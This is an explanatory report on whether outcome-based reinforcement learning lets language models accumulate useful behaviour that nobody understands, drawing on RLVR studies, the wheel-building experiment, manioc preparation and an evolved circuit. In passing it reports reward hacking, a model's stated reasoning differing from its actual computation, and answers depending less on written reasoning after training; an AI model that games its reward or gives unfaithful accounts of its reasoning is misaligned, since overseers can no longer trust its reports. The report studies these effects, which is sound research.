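# Whether selecting on outcomes lets AI systems accumulate useful behaviour that nobody understands

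## The claim, its terms and its premises

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system attempts a task many times, receives a score for each attempt, and changes so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Developers of language models now use it as a standard stage of training, especially for mathematics and programming, and they often score only the final answer. A developer can therefore improve a model at a task without showing it how to do the task or finding out how the model does it. The question is whether useful behaviour can accumulate this way while nobody understands why it works.

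In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a language model with about four billion weights (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), on competition mathematics. At each training step the model wrote eight attempts at each of 128 problems. An attempt scored +1 if its final answer was correct and −1 otherwise. After 460 steps, the model's accuracy on 120 problems from the AIME, a hard American school competition, had risen from 10.00% to 19.32%.

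The answers had also changed visibly. They were much longer, they consistently opened with "Alright, I have this problem", and they used the word "Wait" about 5.7 times each, up from 0.3. It is harder to tell which of these changes improved the answers. Forcing the original model to start with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain, but forcing it to write "Wait" at a fixed kind of place reduced accuracy to 4.48%. The researchers recovered 90.5% of the gain by running both models side by side and using the trained model's top-ranked token (a word or piece of a word) wherever the two models' top-ranked tokens differed, which happened at about 4% of positions. They can therefore identify where in the text most of the gain arises, but why the trained network ranks a better token first at those places is still an open question.

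Studies of the insides of such networks give a partial answer. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that this kind of training changed only 5% to 30% of the weights in each of ten models, which measures how widespread the change is but not what it does. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a one-billion-weight model through 13 saved copies as its accuracy on grade-school problems rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. They planted arithmetic mistakes in its working and trained simple classifiers (probes) to detect them from the network's internal activity. For one type of mistake, the probes scored between 0.798 and 0.840 throughout, with no trend, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The clear internal change they found was at the final answer. The study covers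 one small model and one kind of problem, and a flat probe score cannot rule out changes that the probe was not built to find.

### Training on outcomes

A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In a language model, the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the network. A rollout is one attempt, from the problem to the final answer. The base model is the model before the outcome training under discussion.

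An outcome reward scores only the end of a rollout. A process reward scores each step, so it can penalize an error in the third line of a proof even if the last line is right. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) expresses the distinction with two indicators. One is 1 when the written reasoning is accurate and complete, and the other is 1 when the answer is correct. The reward equals the answer's indicator, regardless of the reasoning.

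The verifier is the program or model that decides whether a final result counts as correct. For a mathematics problem it can compare the answer with a known one, and for code it can run a set of tests. Training a language model on a verifier's outcome rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *ReSyn* (2026) describes a loop in which the model writes several solutions to a question, the verifier returns 1 or 0 for each, and training adjusts the weights to make accepted solutions more likely and rejected ones less likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons about such training, sums up the approach as "check the destination, skip the path". The approach is attractive because for many tasks a person can check an answer without being able to demonstrate a good way to reach it.

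*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the best-known example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained from a base model without first learning from worked demonstrations. Over 10,400 training steps, the model wrote 16 attempts per question, and its average accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Even here, the developers rewarded the model for putting its reasoning and answer between the right tags as well as for its final answers, though they did not constrain the content of the reasoning.

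A simpler way to select on outcomes, called mutate-and-keep search here, needs no calculus. It changes the rule at random, scores the changed version, and keeps it only if it scores higher. Natural selection and much human tinkering work somewhat like this. RLVR uses gradient training instead. The policy stays fixed while it produces a batch of varied rollouts. The algorithm then calculates, for every weight, which direction of change would make the successful rollouts more probable, and moves each weight slightly in that direction.

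That calculation covers only how the weights affect the words. The score is the algorithm's only information about how the words lead to a correct answer.

The two methods also differ in whether they protect earlier gains. Mutate-and-keep search compares the new version with the old one before discarding either, so if the score is reliable, performance on what it measures cannot get worse. Gradient training makes no such comparison, so the next update can undo earlier gains. Zhang and colleagues guarded against this by keeping the saved copy that did best on problems held out from training.

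### Four meanings of "not understood"

Causal opacity is the state in which a behaviour works but the person or system in question does not know why. The phrase "in question" matters, because a behaviour can be opaque to one party and clear to another. At least four different situations get described as not understanding a trained system:

- The designers do not know the mechanism. They can read out every weight and still not know what computation the weights carry out.
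- The designers do not know why the behaviour works in the world. Imagine a controller at a chemical plant that learns to open a valve early, after which the yield goes up. If the learned rule is short, the engineers can read all of it and still have no idea of the chemistry that makes it pay.
- The learner has no model of the causes. It has a habit that pays, and nothing in it that would predict what happens if the habit or the surroundings changed. People can be in this position too, like the participants in a laboratory experiment who made a wheel roll faster without coming to understand what made it faster.
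- The learner's stated reasons are not its causes. It produces an explanation, and something else produced the behaviour.

Addition shows how far these can come apart. Nobody is puzzled about why addition gives correct totals, so the designers fully understand why the behaviour works. The mechanism is another matter. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the company's researchers concede that they do not understand how their models do most of what they do, and then trace how their model Claude works out 36 + 59 without writing down any steps. They found one path that estimates the rough size of the sum and another that determines the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. Yet when someone asks Claude how it got the answer, it describes the school method of carrying the 1. So here the designers knew why the behaviour works and had recovered a good part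 of the mechanism, and the stated reason was still wrong. (Claude picked up this skill from learning to predict text. The case shows that the four situations are separate, and is no evidence about outcome rewards.)

Ignorance of the mechanism can also be temporary. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark partly reverse-engineered how three mid-sized models add. They found that the models represent numbers along a helix and proposed that the models add by manipulating this helix.

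Establishing whether the learner has a model of the causes is harder, because a network can contain the right information without using it. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied addition in successive versions of a seven-billion-weight model, the last of them trained with RLVR. Probes could read the carry digits from the network's activity about equally well before and after RLVR. If the network used those carries as the school method does, changing a carry from 0 to 1 inside it should change one particular digit of the answer and no others. Dalton tried this on 64 pairs of problems. The more successful technique gave the predicted answer in 12.5% of cases for the RLVR model and 1.6% for the earlier version, and another technique never did. Dalton interprets this null result cautiously, because the interventions may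 have targeted the wrong place or the wrong notion of a carry.

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut a model's written reasoning short at successive points and checked whether its answer changed. On 19 of 40 tasks, the answer depended less on the reasoning after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) than before.

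### What counts as accumulation

A rising score doesn't by itself show accumulation. Suppose a base model uses one good trick in 1% of its rollouts. Training may take hundreds of updates to raise that to 99%, and accuracy will climb smoothly throughout, but training will have found only one trick. The best of a million sampled rollouts is also a single lucky find, however good it is.

In this report, behaviour accumulates when an earlier gain stays in place and a later gain builds on it, so that the later gain would have been much less likely, or worth much less, without the earlier one. Suppose a skill needs three parts, each of which turns up independently in one rollout out of 100. All three turn up together in one rollout out of a million. If training can find one part and make it reliable before looking for the next, the expected search is only about 300 rollouts. In general, if a skill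 has *k* parts and each turns up with probability *p*, finding them all at once takes an expected 1/*p*^*k* rollouts, while finding them one at a time takes about *k*/*p*. The second figure is optimistic because it assumes that one success is enough to fix a part in place and that each part is rewarded on its own.

The AIME case has a hint of this structure. Opening with "Alright" alone brought the base model's score to 13.23%, and the trained model's later choices, after the same opening, added another 5.2 percentage points. But Zhang and colleagues did not measure how much the later choices depend on the opening. They also compared finished models, which doesn't show the order in which training found these behaviours. Showing accumulation would require removing the earlier gain and finding that the later one fails to appear or loses its value.

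### The argument in six premises

The case for expecting accumulation without understanding can be set out as follows.

1. Variation: useful behaviour sometimes occurs among the rollouts, if only by chance.
2. Signal: the score tracks usefulness, so that more useful behaviour tends to score higher.
3. Attribution: updates favour what contributed to a good result over what merely happened alongside it. Researchers call the task of working this out credit assignment.
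4. Path: partial progress pays, so that there is a rewarded route from the starting behaviour to the complex one.
5. Retention: later training keeps earlier gains.
6. Transfer: the conditions of use resemble those of training in the respects that matter.

If all six premises hold, each round of training adds something useful and the next round builds on it. Training can then produce behaviour far too complicated to arise by chance in one step, and that behaviour will still work when people use the system. None of the premises requires anyone to understand the behaviour, but understanding may still be the most practical way to check some of them, especially transfer, because a person who knows why something works has a better idea of where it will stop working. Each premise can also hold to a greater or lesser degree. Attribution, for instance, might only need to be right on average over many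 rollouts.

If none of a model's attempts succeed, selection has no successful behaviour to strengthen. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average will fail all of its first eight attempts about 92% of the time. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) counted the problems on which every sampled rollout scored zero. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, these made up 45.6% of one standard set of mathematics problems and 82.9% of a harder set. After one pass of training, the figures were still 39.9% and 78.2%.

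A broken path produces the same flat score for a different reason. The parts of the skill do occur, but a rollout with nine steps right out of ten gets the same score as gibberish, so selection doesn't favour it. However, a flat score on a problem need not mean that either of these premises has failed. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, found that many hard problems stay unlearned even when the model produces correct rollouts for them.

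Training can reinforce useless behaviour when it credits the wrong parts of a rollout. In the usual set-up, as in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025), every token of a rollout receives the same reward, so a pointless digression in a correct solution is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. The effect may cancel out if digressions are equally common in failed rollouts. If they are less common there, the model acquires a habit that doesn't help it solve problems, and anyone who studies the model later may mistake that habit for the cause of its success.

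Lost retention would show up as a falling score on tasks the model used to manage, provided someone still tests them. Agrawal and colleagues describe one way retention could be lost. Many training set-ups penalise the model for straying from a reference version of itself, and when every rollout for a problem scores the same, only that penalty still changes the weights. They warn that this can cause drift, or even unlearning, on hard problems.

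The remaining two failures are worse because the training score looks good throughout. If the signal is wrong, the model gets better at something the designers did not want, which is the problem of reward hacking. If transfer fails, behaviour that was useful in training is not useful elsewhere. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) reports that small language models trained by reinforcement learning on Tic-Tac-Toe improved dramatically. An analysis of their internal activity traced the improvement to better use of features of the prompt, with no sign of strategic reasoning about the game. Such a model could win every game in training and then play badly once someone describes the board differently.

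## Technology and circuits improved without understanding

Anthropologists and psychologists have long argued about a similar claim for human tools. One camp holds that people make good bows, houses and kayaks because they are unusually good at reasoning about causes. The other holds that a bow has too many interacting features for anyone to work out, and that people arrived at good ones by copying what worked and keeping small improvements over many generations. In 2019, Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published an experiment that tested the second view.

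### The wheel experiment

The four researchers asked students in Lille, France, to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could go in any of 12 positions, which allows 20,736 arrangements. The wheel's speed is determined by its moment of inertia (its resistance to changes in its spin) and the position of its centre of mass. Weights close to the axle lower the moment of inertia, so the wheel speeds up more easily. Weights further out at the top and on the downhill side shift the centre of mass and give the wheel a better start, but moving a weight outwards also raises the moment of inertia.

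Fourteen chains of five students took part. Each student had five trials, and the next student in the chain then saw the last two arrangements and their speeds. Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* reported that the average speed rose from 123.6 metres per hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth, against a maximum of about 154. That rise closed about 70% of the gap between the first generation's average and the maximum. After the trials, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster. The last students were no better at this than the first, with an average score of 4.60 out of 10 in the first generation and 4.47 in the fifth.

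The students' understanding remained poor throughout, but Derex overstated this slightly when he told Scientific American, "They had no clue about why it works." The test offered three answers per pair (one wheel, the other, or no difference), so blind guessing would give about 3.3 out of 10, and the students did better than that from the start.

In a second treatment, students in another 14 chains could also pass on a written theory of up to 340 characters. Wheel speed rose at about the same rate as before, and understanding again barely changed, apart from a slight advantage in the last generation. The content of the theories explains much of this. Of the 56 students who inherited one, 15 got a theory about inertia only, 17 about the centre of mass only, 18 something irrelevant, and only six a theory that covered both quantities. The inertia theories were partly correct, but they narrowed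 the kinds of wheel that students tried, mostly to compact, balanced ones. Students who inherited them did better than students without a theory on the test questions about inertia, and worse on those about the centre of mass.

In a 2025 follow-up with 200 people, *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners' exploration*, Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues gave each participant a correct, partly correct or misleading theory, or none. Participants in every group tried about the same number of different wheels, nearly five in five trials, but the theory determined which part of the range they searched. None of the 40 people without a theory worked out the correct one. Of those given the correct theory, 45% still wrote it down at the end, and their final wheels were faster than those of the people without a theory. But 30% of those given the misleading theory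 also repeated it at the end, after five trials of accurate feedback.

### What the students brought with them

François Osiurak, a psychologist in Lyon, thinks technical reasoning drives the improvement of tools. In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, he and his colleagues point out that one of the test's three answers, "no difference", was always wrong. Students who assumed that all three answers were equally common would choose it about a third of the time and lose those points however well they understood the wheel. The group rebuilt the wheel, wrote longer tests without that option, and found that understanding rose along with the wheel's speed.

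The objection weakens the evidence for flat understanding, though perhaps by less than it first seems. If students in every generation chose "no difference" equally often, this would lower all the scores and shrink a real rise without erasing it. The Lyon result also doesn't establish that greater understanding produced the better wheels, since people may learn more from handling better wheels.

A third run of the experiment suggests that the prediction test may also miss some of what people know about building wheels. In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) ran 18 chains in Gothenburg, also without the "no difference" option. The wheels got faster again. Scores on the prediction test were unrelated to wheel speed, but the quality of participants' written theories was related to it, and improved over the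 first four generations. The researchers argue that building wheels is practice at building, while the test asks people to compare two finished wheels. Someone could therefore know useful things about where to put the weights and still do badly on the test. But the participants also read their predecessors' theories, so some of the improvement in theories may be copying.

Olivier Morin, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History who was not involved in the study, raised an objection that does not depend on the test. "Learners do not tinker at random," he told Scientific American, adding that the students avoided arrangements that made the wheel worse in both respects. The Lille researchers had also found that most of the wheels had their centre of mass either on the axle or in the upper quarter on the downhill side, where it helps. They concede that the students'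 intuition sped up progress, and they could not tell whether it came from an innate feel for physics, experience with similar objects or school. Boyd replied by citing an earlier experiment in which people built virtual totem poles, using tools to make other tools. The harder he and Derex made the task, the more people gained from seeing others' work. But they compared people who could learn from others with people who could not, and Morin's point is about what both groups already knew.

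To separate the two, an experimenter has to make understanding impossible. Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex did this in two experiments with 900 people, reported in *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution of technology*. Some participants adjusted the weights of a simulated wheel. Others moved four unlabelled sliders that followed the same hidden physics. For a third group, the researchers shuffled the payoffs, so each slider setting had a fixed but random reward and a good setting gave no hint about where to find a better one. In the first experiment, average payoffs still rose by 1.29 pence per generation in the shuffled condition, compared with 1.61 for the sliders that followed the physics and 1.23 for the wheel.

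So copying and keeping can raise a score without any understanding. But when payoffs are shuffled, finding a good setting doesn't help the chain find a better one. The chain improves by keeping the best settings it has tried. In terms of the six premises, this condition shows retention working without a path, which falls short of accumulation as defined earlier.

Participants earned more when there was a pattern to find, partly because people tend to start with symmetrical settings, which happen to suit the wheel. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore asked for the slowest wheel that still rolled and made one weight heavier than the others. The pattern still helped, but mostly during the first three generations. Saral and colleagues connect this to a "complexity barrier", where the features of a good design depend on one another so closely that a rough idea of how it works no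 longer predicts which changes will improve it. For example, a stronger bowstring may speed up the arrow but also add vibration that makes the bow worse overall. Improvement then depends more on keeping lucky changes, and a chain with one person per generation produces few of them.

The 2019 experiment still shows that a chain of people can bring a design close to its best without any of them being able to explain it well, and without their understanding growing as fast as performance. It doesn't show that people with no relevant knowledge could do the same. The students' intuitions supplied much of the useful variation, and the rest of the improvement came from testing on the track and copying. Outside the laboratory, *Cultural evolution*, a 2021 commentary in *Current Biology*, discusses a study of bow-making among the Hadza, a foraging people in Tanzania, and similarly concludes that sophisticated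 technology can evolve without *complete* causal understanding.

All the wheel tasks also have a fixed best answer. Saral and colleagues note that real technology often advances when people put an old solution to a new use or combine parts from different fields. They add that this may require more reasoning than adjusting four weights.

### Manioc and the problem of delayed harm

A student in Lille learned within minutes whether a change had worked, but some practices take years to show their results. The standard example is the preparation of manioc, or cassava, a starchy root that is a staple across much of the tropics. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes it in his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*. Bitter varieties contain compounds that release cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape and grate the roots, wash the pulp, and separate it into fibre, starch and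 liquid. They boil the liquid into a drink and let the solids stand for about two more days before baking them.

Suppose one of these women wonders which steps she needs. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents the immediate symptoms of poisoning, so if she stops there she saves hours of work and her family seems well. The harm from small doses of cyanide builds up over years, as goitre or nerve damage, and by then she has no particular reason to blame the cooking. Any test she could run in a few months would favour the shortcut. She is reasoning sensibly from her own evidence, but her family would be safer if she copied her mother.

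Individual learning fails here because the harm appears too late and too faintly for one person to connect it with its cause. Selection can still spread the full routine over a longer period if families that keep it stay healthier and other people copy healthy families, even though nobody knows what the routine prevents. Henrich notes that the Portuguese took manioc from South America to Africa in the seventeenth century without the methods for making it safe, and cyanide poisoning from badly prepared manioc is still a health problem in parts of Africa.

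The case is better evidence for how a practice survives than for how it began. Nobody recorded how the routine was invented, and some of its steps may have come from people who noticed that bitter roots made them ill. Faithful copying also preserves useless steps, because people who can't tell which steps matter keep them all.

### A circuit that nobody designed

Human examples always leave some doubt about how much the people involved had worked out. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, ran a search that selected among circuits, which cannot work anything out. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the search, which used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose cells and connections software can rearrange. An evolutionary algorithm proposed arrangements, loaded each one onto the real chip and measured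 how well it performed. Better arrangements were more likely to be used, with random changes, to produce the next generation. This is a population version of the mutate-and-keep search described earlier.

The task was to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. An engineer would normally give such a circuit a clock to time the incoming waves. According to Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021), Thompson's circuit had no clock and no external components, yet after thousands of generations it could tell the tones apart. The score depended only on the output, so the algorithm did not favour designs that a person could follow.

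The resulting circuit was hard to understand. It could use a 10-by-10 array of cells, but many were idle, and Thompson could fix their outputs at a constant value without affecting performance. A few other cells had no chain of connections to the working part of the circuit, yet performance suffered when he fixed their outputs. They must have influenced the rest of the circuit by a route not shown in the wiring diagram, perhaps through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling between neighbouring cells.

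The circuit also depended on its surroundings. It worked reliably only over a range of about 10°C, roughly the range the chip had experienced during evolution. Performance dropped when Thompson moved the design to another area of the same chip, although further selection there restored it. According to later accounts, the design was also unreliable on other chips of the same model. Such chips differ slightly in their physical properties, and the algorithm had tuned the circuit to those of one small area of silicon.

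Every candidate ran on the same patch at ordinary room temperatures, so the scoring did not penalise designs that relied on those conditions. Scoring each candidate on several chips at several temperatures would favour more robust circuits, but somebody has to suspect that temperature matters before adding it to the test.

### Is AI training like a tradition?

*The unreasonable effectiveness of irrational intelligence*, a 2026 essay by the machine-learning researcher Andrew Trask, compares neural networks to ritual handwashing, which Jewish communities practised long before anyone knew about germs. He thinks early AI researchers, who tried to build systems from explicit logical rules, failed because they insisted on reasons, and that neural networks succeeded by keeping whatever worked. His example is a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Commentators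 thought the move was a mistake, and the program could not have explained it using Go theory.

Trask also argues that tradition deserves more trust than it gets. A scientific study tests a narrow claim quickly, so its conclusion may hold only for the conditions it examined. A tradition tests a whole way of living against famine, plague and whatever else happens over many centuries. This is very slow and people die in the process, but the practices that survive have passed a much broader test. In this respect, he groups modern AI with tradition rather than with scientific studies.

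The two processes are alike in an important way, since both can preserve a useful behaviour that nobody can justify. The manioc case shows that dropping a practice because nobody can justify it may be a mistake. But a people's survival is weak evidence for any one of its customs, because useless customs survived along with useful ones. Training can also preserve useless habits, since nothing in it directly removes a habit that neither helps nor hurts. Trask therefore oversimplifies in writing that a belief stays in a network's weights as long as it improves the score and "not one step longer". Language models also learn first from human writing, which includes a great deal of science, so they inherit explanations as well as habits. The students in Lille similarly had useful ideas before they came to the wheel.

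The differences are larger than the essay allows:

- Training is fast. A custom may need generations to prove itself, while a verifier can score an answer in seconds. Trask counts speed among the advantages of science, and AI training shares it.
- The number of trials is far greater. A thousand years holds about 40 human generations, although many families run the experiment side by side. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through thousands of rounds of updates in a single training run.
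- The test is narrow. A verifier's check on a final answer is exactly the sort of slice that Trask warns about. A harm that takes ten years to appear, like the one from badly prepared manioc, would never enter the score.
- Different people bear the errors. Those who follow a bad custom suffer from it themselves, and their suffering is part of what eventually removes the custom. A failed attempt in training costs some computing time. Once a model is in use, its mistakes fall on the people who rely on it, and the model changes only if a developer hears of the harm and trains against it.

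## How a reward changes behaviour without identifying a cause

A student in Lille who saw a wheel's speed could think about which weight to move next. When a language model trains on outcome rewards, a formula determines the next change. It uses one number per rollout to adjust billions of parameters, and it contains no description of the task.

### The REINFORCE update

The classic version of the formula, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) sets out the version for language models.

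Suppose the policy gives answer *y* to a question with probability π(*y*), and the verifier gives that answer the score *R*(*y*). The average score is the sum of π(*y*)*R*(*y*) over all possible answers. Changing the weights changes the probabilities but not the score of any particular answer, so

∇(average score) = Σ *R*(*y*) ∇π(*y*),

where ∇, the gradient, is a list of how fast a quantity changes as each weight changes.

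Nobody can add this up over every possible answer. But ∇π(*y*) equals π(*y*) ∇log π(*y*), and a sum weighted by π(*y*) is just an average over answers that the policy itself produces. The trainer can therefore sample a few answers and average *R*(*y*) ∇log π(*y*) over them. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. After each rollout, the update is

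change in weights = α (*R* − *b*) Σ ∇log π(*a* | *s*),

where the sum runs over the tokens *a* of the rollout, *s* is the text before each token, α is a small step size and *b* is a number called the baseline. Each term in the sum is the direction that would make that token more probable in that place. If the rollout scored above the baseline, the weights move in that direction, and if it scored below, they move the opposite way.

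Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces noise. If a model already solves a problem 90% of the time, another success adds little information. With a baseline of 0.9, a success counts as +0.1 and a failure as −0.9. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the standard proof that this doesn't change the average direction of the update. The probabilities of all the options at a given point must add up to 1, so a push of the same size on whichever option comes up cancels out on average. On average, the update weights each choice by its advantage, which is how much better the policy does after making that choice than it usually does from that point.

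The formula leaves out two things. The first is a model of the environment. If the system being trained is a robot instead of a language model, the probability of a whole rollout is a product of terms for what the robot does and terms for how the world responds. Taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum. The terms for the world do not contain the robot's weights, so their gradient is zero, and training doesn't require a model of how the world works.

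The formula also contains no information about why the answer scored well, because *R* is only a number. If a sound proof and a lucky guess reach the same final answer, *R* multiplies their tokens' gradients by the same amount. The network may well contain relevant knowledge from its earlier training on text, which affects the answers it produces, but the formula does not use that knowledge separately.

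### GRPO: comparing a rollout with its siblings

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), for years a standard method, trains a second network to predict the score and uses that prediction as the baseline, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now common in RLVR, instead samples a group of answers to the same question and uses their average score as the baseline.

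Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a score of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average score is 0.25, so every token in the two correct attempts gets a weight of +0.75 and every token in the six wrong ones gets −0.25. If all eight attempts score the same, every weight is zero.

GRPO in its original form also divides these numbers by the standard deviation of the group's scores, according to the formulas in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026). In the example, the weights become about +1.73 and −0.58. If only one of the eight attempts had succeeded, that attempt would have received about +2.65, so rare successes count for more. The division changes the average direction of training, so a variant called Dr. GRPO leaves it out. GRPO also limits ("clips") how much a single batch can change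 the probability of an answer.

Another variant compares each rollout's score with the average score of the others, which keeps the estimate unbiased. Including the rollout's own score in that average does little harm. With eight rollouts, it makes the average estimate one-eighth smaller without changing its direction.

*CoRPO* (2025) points out that GRPO compares a rollout's score with those of the others in its group, not with an absolute standard of correctness. It can therefore reward a wrong answer when scoring allows partial credit, because the best of eight wrong answers scores above their average. This cannot happen when the only scores are 0 and 1, because a wrong answer then never scores above average.

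### Every rollout is a small experiment

If a hospital compares patients who chose to take a drug with patients who didn't, any difference in their outcomes could be due to the drug or to whatever made some of them choose it. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning the drug at random.

A policy makes its choices in much the same way. At each point it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a random-number generator picks one. Among rollouts that share the same text up to that point, only chance determines how each one continues. If one continuation succeeds more often, the choice of continuation caused the difference. The baseline works like the trial's control group, and the advantage is the estimated effect of the treatment.

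A drug trial can show that a drug works before anybody knows how, and outcome training can likewise reinforce a useful behaviour without showing why it works. For example, the chemical plant controller described earlier could learn from randomly varied timings that opening the valve early leads to a higher reward.

The experiment also measures the effect of a choice given how the current policy continues from it. A student who can't solve quadratic equations gains nothing from setting one up correctly. Similarly, in multi-step reasoning, an early step may increase the reward only once the later steps are reliable.

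The experiment is also very noisy, because a single score is used to judge thousands of choices at once. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) calls the variance of REINFORCE notorious. By the usual standards of clinical trials, detecting a step that raises success from 30% to 60% would take about 40 rollouts with the step and 40 without. Detecting one that raises it from 45% to 46% would take about 39,000 of each. Training doesn't have to establish whether each step helps, since small pushes in the right direction add up over many updates, but a great deal of random variation accumulates with them.

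### A useful step and an idle habit

Natural selection also increases whatever goes along with success, and biologists have an exact way to write this down. The Price equation, named after George Price, splits the change in the average of a trait into two parts. In the form given by *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026), it is

change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w* Δ*z*) / *w̄*.

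Here *z* is an individual's value of the trait, *w* is its fitness (how many copies it leaves), *w̄* is the average fitness, Cov is covariance and E is the average over the population. The first part describes selection, in which a trait spreads if individuals that have it leave more copies. The second part covers changes during copying, such as mutation, and is zero if the copies are exact. *The Price equation program* (2018) applies the equation to a trait that an individual either has or lacks, so *z* is 1 or 0.

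In a very simple form of outcome training, a policy produces 1,000 rollouts, the trainer keeps the successful ones, and the next policy reproduces the mixture of behaviour among them. In this example, half of the rollouts contain a useful step, A, and succeed 60% of the time, compared with 30% for the rest. A habit, H, such as a stock phrase, has no effect on success but appears in 80% of the rollouts with A and 20% of those without it.

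| Rollout contains | Number produced | Number successful |
|---|---|---|
| A and H | 400 | 240 |
| A only | 100 | 60 |
| H only | 100 | 30 |
| Neither | 400 | 120 |
| Total | 1,000 | 450 |

A appeared in 500 of the 1,000 rollouts and 300 of the 450 successes, so its share rises from 50% to 67%. H also appeared in 500 rollouts, and in 270 of the successes, so its share rises from 50% to 60% even though it didn't help, an effect geneticists call hitchhiking.

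The Price equation gives the same figures. If a success counts as fitness 1 and a failure as 0, the average fitness is 0.45. The covariance with success is 0.075 for A and 0.045 for H. Dividing each covariance by 0.45 gives a rise of 16.7 percentage points for A and 10 for H. Neither calculation distinguishes a trait that causes success from one that only accompanies it.

The difference appears when H is compared within rollouts that have A. Before selection, 400 of those 500 rollouts contained H, and afterwards 240 of 300 did, which is 80% in both cases. Among rollouts with the same value of A, H makes no difference to success, so selection doesn't change its share. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law* (Frank, 2025) separates the two effects in a selection term that covers several traits at once. Each trait's change depends on its direct association with fitness,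 with the other traits held constant, and on its correlation with traits that are directly associated with fitness. H has no direct association with fitness, so all ten points of its change come from its correlation with A.

This limits how common the habit becomes. If the trainer repeats the procedure, the odds of A double each time, from 1:1 to 2:1 to 4:1. After five rounds, A appears in about 97% of rollouts and H in about 78%. H then levels off just below 80%.

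The Price equation is an accounting identity that holds for any process of this kind, so it can't be evidence that training works like evolution. Frank describes his own version as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis.

If the idle habit H comes after A in the text, A is already settled when the experiment on H happens, so the average result is zero. But if H comes first and makes A more likely, H gets credit of its own. Rollouts that begin with H then succeed 54% of the time, and the others 36%. The experiment correctly shows that writing H improves the current policy's chances, even though another policy could go straight to A without it. The opening "Alright" in the AIME example, which helped the base model even on its own, may be a habit of this kind.

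### Where gradient training departs from selection

Training changes a neural network's mixture of rollouts by changing its weights, not by copying rollouts. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) analyses a simple case, a policy that chooses among fixed behaviours and has one adjustable number for each. Under gradient training, each number changes in proportion to the behaviour's current share times the gap between its score and the average score. This is nearly the replicator equation, a standard model of natural selection, but in that equation the expression gives the change in the share itself.

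The difference between the replicator equation and plain gradient training matters for rare behaviour. Suppose there are two behaviours with a constant gap between their scores. Under the replicator equation, a useful behaviour that occurs 1% of the time spreads about 25 times more slowly than one that occurs half the time. Under plain gradient training, it spreads about 640 times more slowly. A version called natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities, matches the replicator equation exactly. A useful behaviour can therefore appear in the rollouts and be credited correctly, but still take a very long time to become common.

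The 80% ceiling also depends on two assumptions that do not hold in real training. The first is that the sample is large enough for chance to average out. In a small batch, the successful rollouts with A may contain H more often than the failures do, and then the update strengthens H separately from A. The next batch may reverse this. Over many small batches, the share of H among rollouts with A drifts at random. If it reaches 100%, it stays there, because no rollouts without H are left to compare. If the trainer only copies successes and nothing reintroduces variation, the share must eventually end at 100% or zero. Since its expected value stays at 80%, the probability that it ends at 100% is 80%.

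Gradient training has a weaker version of the same effect. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) models REINFORCE updates for two actions, cooperating and defecting, as an average drift plus random noise. In its equation, the noise has less effect as the probability of either action approaches 1, so an action that has become nearly certain by chance tends to stay that way. Larger batches slow these random changes.

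The second assumption is that the policy can adjust A and H separately. A network uses the same weights in many places, so an update that strengthens A may also strengthen H. Suppose each time the odds of A double, half of that change (measured in log-odds) carries over to H. The share of H among rollouts with A would rise from 80% to 85% after one doubling and to about 96% after five. H does not affect the score, so the reward would not push it back down. Shared weights could equally well weaken H, depending on the network. A small penalty on length would remove some idle habits, because H would then lower the score slightly.

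### Does the trained system pursue reward?

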